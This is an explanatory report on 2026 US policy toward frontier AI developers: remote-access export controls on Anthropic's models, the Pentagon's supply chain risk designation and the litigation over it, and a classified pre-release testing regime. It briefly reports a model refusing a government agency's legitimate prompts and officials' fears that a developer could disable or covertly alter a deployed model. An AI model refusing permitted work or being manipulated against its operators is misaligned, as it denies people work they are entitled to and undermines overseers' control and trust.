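Before June 2026, the government had looked at remote computing several times and generally decided that it was not an export. Companies can ask BIS how its rules apply to a planned business, and BIS publishes some of its replies as advisory opinions. Three of these opinions deal with the cloud, where customers use somebody else's servers or the software running on them.

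In the earliest decision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that rent out computing power over the internet. It found that the service was not subject to its rules, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. If a customer produced controlled data on the rented machines and exported it, the provider was not the exporter.

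In 2011 BIS extended this reasoning to the provider's own staff. Foreign technicians who maintained the servers could come across customers' controlled data, and BIS said the provider did not need deemed export licenses for them. *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* (deButts, 2014) notes that showing a foreign technician any controlled technology other than the customers' content could still require a license. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with controlled model weights could therefore need a license, even though one who only maintains servers holding customers' files would not.

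*Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is the opinion that covers the situation most like a chatbot, in which customers run an application on an American server without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to the server, where the software processes it and returns the results. BIS concluded that "there is no export of software" in this arrangement, even if the user was a foreign government and the application was restricted encryption software. API access to Fable 5 works in much the same way.

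Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that all three were still on BIS's website in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) likewise reports that BIS's position in January 2026 was that cloud computing services are not exports.

The opinions apply only to the facts the companies described, and Latham & Watkins says BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. The 2009 opinion was about a provider that could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer can read the requests and its own product writes the replies. In 2014 BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", even though there was no export of software. The government could use that clause to argue that a model's dangerous answers are exports, but it gives little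 support for requiring a license for every answer.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Since at least 2024, Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote use. The House passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting time on American AI chips that they aren't allowed to buy.

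The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would add "remote access" alongside "export" throughout the 2018 act. The bill defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item in another location, if the commerce secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition isn't limited to computer chips, and it would fit the June directive well. It would cover a foreigner in San Francisco as well as one in Shanghai, as long as the servers were somewhere else.

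The Remote Access Security Act would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had the power to require licenses for remote access. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version, said that bad actors can train AI models on remote American chips and that BIS "has no authority to require a license". The bill was still pending on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). By then, Lutnick had been controlling remote access to Fable 5 for nearly two weeks.

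The bill is good evidence of how lawmakers and BIS understood the law, but it doesn't settle what the law means. Congress sometimes passes a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and the views of House members in 2026 are a weak guide to what Congress meant in 2018. In its announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), Senator Dave McCormick's office described the 2018 act as not "explicitly" addressing remote access, which is more cautious than McCormick's later remark.

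BIS's conduct since June is perhaps more telling. When it wanted to limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in November 2026, it required licenses for shipping the chips to the data centers rather than declaring remote use an export (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

### The power over emerging technology

The government's best reply is that the model's answers are dangerous and that Commerce has broad power over emerging technology. Congress allowed interim controls so that Commerce could act before new inventions were added to its control list. A model that can write working exploits is plausibly both emerging and essential to national security. The government could argue that any answer can carry controlled technology out of the country and that nobody can reliably filter the answers. It could add that advisory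 opinions written for rented servers and online software don't prevent the secretary from responding to a new danger.

This is a reasonable argument for controlling Mythos-class models in some way. It is a weaker argument for Lutnick's order, because the emerging-technology section covers the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of technology. The section gives Commerce more freedom to choose which technologies to control, but it doesn't expand the meaning of "export". It also refers to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Mayer Brown's account of the letter mentions no such identification, and Kessler told Congress that the letter went through no interagency review.

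Commerce might have done better with a power that doesn't require an export. BIS pointed out in its 2009 opinion that Americans need a license for any service they know will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, even if the service involves no item under its rules. The 2018 act also allows controls on Americans' activities relating to foreign military intelligence services. A rule about services would suit API access better than a rule about shipments. But it would require some connection to such weapons work or military intelligence services, so it would give little support to a ban on Canadian software developers.

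### A worldwide ban based on a few countries

The military-intelligence rule has a similar scope problem, because it concerns only intelligence users in named countries. Lutnick required a license for every foreign person in the world. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the ban covered citizens of close allies and cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models.

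The rule does cover diversion, in which an item goes to an acceptable customer and then ends up with a forbidden one. Officials could argue that any foreign account, even one in Singapore or Canada, might belong to a Chinese intelligence officer using a false name. But the officer could just as easily pretend to be American, and the letter didn't restrict Americans. The worry about anonymous accounts also doesn't explain why Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew, should lose access.

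BIS normally uses is-informed letters much more narrowly, to require a license for dealings with specific counterparties, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis, regardless of country or use, "without precedent". The government would probably have to rely on the emerging-technology power to defend the breadth of the ban, because that power isn't limited to named countries in the same way.

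If BIS can treat access to a model as an export, Mayer Brown warns, companies other than Anthropic that sell AI products over the internet could need licenses, especially for tools that find software vulnerabilities. Foreign employees who maintain those systems could need licenses too. The firm suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, using a control list category for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. Developers would then know in advance which models the government wanted to control.

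### China's draft list

China has proposed a more explicit rule. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer could apparently serve foreign customers from servers in China without a license, but would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt.

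This is close to the distinction BIS drew in its cloud opinions between sending software abroad and letting foreigners use it remotely. The American government's stated worry in June was that foreigners could get dangerous answers from a model. The Chinese rule would not prevent that, but it would make clear to developers which activity needs permission. The list is still a draft, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect.

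### What a court can review

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act. That law generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments, and it lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or lacks sufficient evidence. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on rulemaking, hearings and court review (50 U.S.C. 4821).

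Commerce therefore didn't need to ask for comments before sending the letter, and a judge can't strike it down under the Administrative Procedure Act merely because the jailbreak was minor. By contrast, when Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation, the government had to submit the administrative record behind its decision, and the judge called that record "slim" (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

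A company under an export order can still bring constitutional claims or argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers, but a statutory challenge is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a Commerce Department trade blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the listing, holding that a challenger must show that the agency plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. The argument that remote access isn't an export may not meet that standard, even if a judge thinks Commerce probably misread the word "export".

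Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the directive set aside. Legion is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It said the loss of Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under laws including the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

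Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and there is no public sign of a ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. The government could now argue that the case is moot, meaning that a court has nothing left to decide. It made that argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023), a dispute over computer files for 3-D printed guns, after the State Department stopped regulating the export of those files. Legion could reply that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. Courts are often reluctant to drop a case when the defendant can resume the disputed conduct.

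Anthropic, which received the letter, was not a party to the suit. When reporters asked about it, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership".

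## What happens when the Pentagon calls an AI company a supply chain risk?

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from its systems and require other contractors to keep them out of military work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. He relied on two statutes. A federal court in California has ruled against him on one, and an appeals court in Washington has ruled for him on the other. For now, Anthropic cannot do Pentagon work but can sell to the rest of the government.

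### Two laws about sabotage

The older law, section 3252 of title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that suppliers in a globalized computer industry could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or "otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence, terrorists and other hostile elements, according to an August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

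Before using section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also tell Congress which milder measures he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The company gets no hearing beforehand, presumably because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no due process rights. The exclusion covers systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, and the technology that goes into them. It does not cover other agencies or a contractor's unrelated business.

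The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose key provision is section 4713 of title 41. Its definition is wider because the threat can come from "any person", not only an adversary, and it is enough that this person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. An agency normally has to give the company notice and a chance to respond first, but it can act immediately if national security urgently requires it. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the company then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

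Neither law mentions a supplier that openly limits what customers may do with its product.

### What Anthropic refused

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to DW. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

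In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

Dario Amodei defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not address what AI makes possible.

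The weapons limit was therefore mostly a safety condition, a maker's warning that its product isn't fit for a particular job. The surveillance limit was partly the same kind of warning and partly a judgment about what a government should be allowed to do. Anthropic was open about this, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second that the military needs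 it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

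Section 3252 did not authorize a ban as broad as the one in Hegseth's post. Within weeks, Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) pointed out that the law covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon. Read literally, the post would have stopped Amazon, a defense contractor, from selling Anthropic computing power.

Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4 in two letters, one under each statute (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). Anthropic (2026) said in its court brief that it did not receive the secretary's written determination until March 19, ten days after it sued.

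The analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, rose again when it asked for a role in approving operations, and became unacceptable as the company grew "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft on March 4, the day the letters arrived.

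### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and commanders, not a software vendor, decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is correct, this is a serious objection, because a commander can't plan an operation that depends on getting a supplier's approval by phone.

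Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, made much the same argument to the D.C. Circuit in May, warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

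### The California rulings

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the section 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. Section 3252 can bar judicial review when the secretary limits disclosure of his reasons, but the government had filed its whole record publicly. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. The Pentagon had praised the company for two years while the same restrictions were in force, and nobody raised a supply chain concern until the dispute reached the newspapers. She also found that Anthropic, a domestic company with a large federal business,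 was entitled to notice before losing that business.

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not a company's open position on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth repeated the statute's phrase about less intrusive measures without discussing any, and the risk assessment came from Michael rather than the under secretary for intelligence.

Anthropic showed that it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. The government offered no evidence against this. It stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many defense software vendors could do that if they wanted to.

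Her ruling allows the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The Washington rulings

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the beginning, declining on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

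At the May 19 hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*). Judge Gregory Katsas was more worried about the technology. He suggested that even setting aside the rhetoric and the supposed kill switch, the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model.

The court adopted Katsas's view on September 25, upholding the exclusion by two votes to one. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion about the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic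 fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The courts disagree partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 requires a judge to ask whether Anthropic is an adversary that might commit sabotage, while section 4713 lets a judge ask whether anyone might manipulate the product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

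But the judges also disagreed about whether the fear was reasonable. Lin is more persuasive on secret sabotage, since the Pentagon audited Anthropic's existing technology for malicious changes and never claimed to have found any. Katsas's concern is harder to dismiss if it includes changes that Anthropic would make in good conscience, such as training a future Claude to refuse certain surveillance work.

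On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

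### When a safeguard counts as a defect

Michael's memo comes close to calling Anthropic's safeguard the defect. It says that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" amount to an operational veto, which "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk". Likewise, the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) begins by saying that the Pentagon acted after Anthropic "refused to relax contractual prohibitions" on the use of Claude.

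The restrictions can't be the whole explanation, since the Pentagon had tolerated them for two years. Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism triggered the designation. The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly. Either way, officials did not object to Claude's performance. Anthropic said that, apart from the negotiations over the restrictions, it had heard only praise from its government customers.

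These restrictions were also only contractual promises, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas's reasoning could extend to safeguards inside the model. Developers train models to refuse some requests and consider this training a safety measure, but a buyer who wants those requests answered could call it manipulation of the product's design.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious. The government's lawyers nevertheless repeatedly cited the incident as a reason not to trust the company.

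A developer could partly protect itself by listing in the contract everything its model will refuse. Katsas was writing about functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", so his reasoning should not cover a clearly excluded use. But the word "deems" leaves much of that judgment to the Pentagon.

### What a designation adds to losing a customer

A military customer can reasonably insist on an any-lawful-use clause, test every new version, refuse updates it doesn't trust and buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another vendor. If the Pentagon had accepted, it would have been free of Anthropic's restrictions without using either statute.

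The designation also gives the Pentagon control over what other companies buy. The government's best reason for wanting this control is that Claude could still reach military systems inside a contractor's product after the Pentagon canceled its own contracts. Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this concern and that ordinary procurement rules appear to provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors. The government did not defend the ban on all commercial activity and conceded that the ban had no basis in the statute, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

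Contractors reacted before any court had ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the orders. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for civilian work it was doing for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

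The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows only the narrower exclusion, from Pentagon work, but lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude in its accounting department may decide that separating its Pentagon work from the rest of its business isn't worth the trouble. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains of this uncertainty and the wider range of conduct that can now count as a risk in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

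### Agencies that lost Claude

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it that day, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it the next day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks for all the department's users, including the staff of the agency that defends civilian government networks against hackers.

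The timing was bad for cyber defense. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on March 2 that his department was dropping Anthropic. Five weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos, and Bessent led the administration's response to the model's hacking abilities.

The injunction limited the damage by letting civilian agencies return to Claude. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, by about mid-April, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the Pentagon was apparently adopting Mythos for security work while the Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic might sabotage its own software.

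The Pentagon went ahead with the removal elsewhere. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting software.

### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". If the deal included such a layer, the Pentagon was willing to accept some safeguards, as long as the vendor had no say over lawful uses. Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so other companies face the same demand Anthropic rejected.

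Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's rivals, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the Pentagon's actions would discourage professional debate about how AI could be misused.

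## How does the government test models before release, and what does it keep secret?

The government tests new models under a voluntary process that President Trump created with Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. A developer offers a model, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model", and selected organizations get to use it before the public does. The test is classified for good reasons, but the administration has much weaker reasons for also withholding the rules of the process, the names of the selected organizations and the legal basis for the arrangement.

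### What the order sets up

Trump planned to sign a broader order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The version he signed, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to build a testing process: the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Defense Department) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (acting for Homeland Security). They had to consult the White House and NIST, the Commerce laboratory that houses CAISI. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI was already testing frontier models by agreement with their developers.

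The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack, and set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department. The order is slightly unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on individual models, but it doesn't assign those rulings to any other official. The director doesn't have to consult anyone from Commerce.

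The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. The order also does not call for testing how well a developer's safeguards hold up, which officials and Anthropic argued about in June.

Developers can't run a classified test themselves, so the order lets them ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

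Under the order, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Fortune (2026) described this as a period before "broader release", but the public release comes after the partner release, and the order sets no limit on the time between the two. A developer that follows every step could therefore wait much longer than 30 days between giving the government access and selling the model to everyone.

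The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The idea is to give defenders a head start, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Under the order, operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help with defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order has no rule for what happens when government testing finds a problem with a model. It doesn't authorize any official to delay the release or require the developer to fix anything. It also leaves open whether testers get the model's weights or only API access, though it provides for protecting developers' confidential information and intellectual property.

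The order's testing section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing the testing provisions as authority for a licensing system, but it doesn't limit export controls, which rest on an act of Congress. Commerce used export controls against Anthropic ten days later. A developer can't enforce the disclaimer in court, because the order creates no rights against the government.

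### The June 5 memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. It is largely about getting the newest commercial models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two directives together as a turn toward caution, a description that fits the order better than the memorandum.

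The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) expands the NSA's dealings with the companies whose models it assesses, though it doesn't regulate public releases. It gave the NSA and several departments 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and sharing intelligence about threats. The NSA also uses frontier models in its own work, so it is a customer of some of the companies whose models it tests.

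The memorandum also gives the White House control over what the public learns about test methods. Military and intelligence agencies had to draw up standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security and submit them to the science adviser and the national cyber director, who review them before publication, "where appropriate". The memorandum calls for a classified annex, so part of the policy is secret.

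Trump rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. Biden had made CAISI, under its earlier name, the main point of contact for developers who wanted the government to test their models. The new memorandum gives CAISI no role.

The contract terms in the memorandum come almost directly from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. National security agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant waivers for up to a year but must report each one to the White House. A developer that wants government business therefore has another reason to stay on good terms with the officials who review its models.

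### How the process worked with GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of the process because the agencies hadn't finished the framework. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials had acted in Anthropic's case three days after the launch.

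OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies and said it expected to add more the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

The model was a plausible candidate for special treatment. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model's strongest version was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below "critical" on the company's own scale of cyber risk. OpenAI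 had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

The accounts differ on who chose the 20 companies. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved it. A list of records from a later lawsuit supports Axios. It includes messages the government sent to AI developers between June 25 and September 17, identifying trusted partners that Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes as "cleared for pre-release access". The government drew the names from confidential customer lists it had received. So it appears that developers proposed customers and officials decided which could have the model.

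The restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended after 12 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed that phrase, saying OpenAI didn't need permission. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already announced the previous evening that it would launch the model on July 9. The government has not published what its testers found during the restrictions, or explained why a model that only 20 companies could use in June was safe for everyone in July.

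There is little evidence about later models. The messages about trusted partners continued for more than two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available, so the government was still clearing customers for at least one model. Bot Mutiny describes the messages without identifying the models. Some may concern Mythos 5, which Anthropic was already limiting to selected partners, rather than a new model.

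### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the most detailed argument that the government now effectively licenses models. The think tank argues that the administration decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. It regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. On this view, OpenAI made its agreement under pressure, even though the government sent it no letter.

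The administration replies that no rule compels anyone to take part. The order describes the framework as voluntary, disclaims licensing and contains no penalty for a company that ignores it. The government had issued no order against OpenAI, and the company described its cooperation as a choice. Shortly after the executive order came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray called it "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), but pointed to the substantial system it created for classified testing and review before release.

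The administration is right about the law. An AI developer that skips the framework breaks no known rule, whereas a drug company commits an offense if it sells a new medicine without approval. But Jeffrey Kessler and Emil Michael have spoken fairly openly about possibly using export controls against such a developer. Techopedia also relays a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. That report is secondhand and may be wrong, but it is consistent with Kessler and Michael's public statements.

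The threat of export controls can work even if their legal basis is doubtful. A developer that ignored the government and received a letter like Anthropic's might eventually persuade a court that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but in the meantime it would lose its newest product, possibly for longer than the review would have taken. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, calling the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability" in the coming weeks. It added that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

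GPT-5.6 is therefore good evidence for the licensing claim. OpenAI wanted to launch openly, but the government asked it not to, and OpenAI waited until the government was satisfied. It is less clear that the framework the agencies completed afterwards amounts to licensing. There is no public case of a developer refusing to take part or of the government permanently blocking a model. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported in August that the framework would not apply to open models. These are a large part of the industry, and a comprehensive licensing system would presumably include them.

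"Licensing" is also a generous term for the process. A license applicant can normally read the standard, learn when to expect a decision and appeal a denial. As far as the public knows, OpenAI had none of these protections. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could use this freedom to favor friends, for instance by giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model and denying it to the Democrats. It presents this as a hypothetical and has no evidence of such favoritism, but outsiders couldn't detect it without published criteria or a list of partners.

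### What the administration has withheld

The government began removing information before Trump signed the order. In May, the Commerce Department took CAISI's testing agreements with AI developers off its website. In June, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, which would explain why they ended suddenly, as members of Congress asked in August. CAISI still publishes technical guidance, but readers can't learn from it how risky a particular model is.

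The administration announced GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in a press release on July 14. The order had called for the clearinghouse so that companies and agencies could coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The White House did not identify the participating companies, their terms or the program's legal authority, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed to obtain the missing documents.

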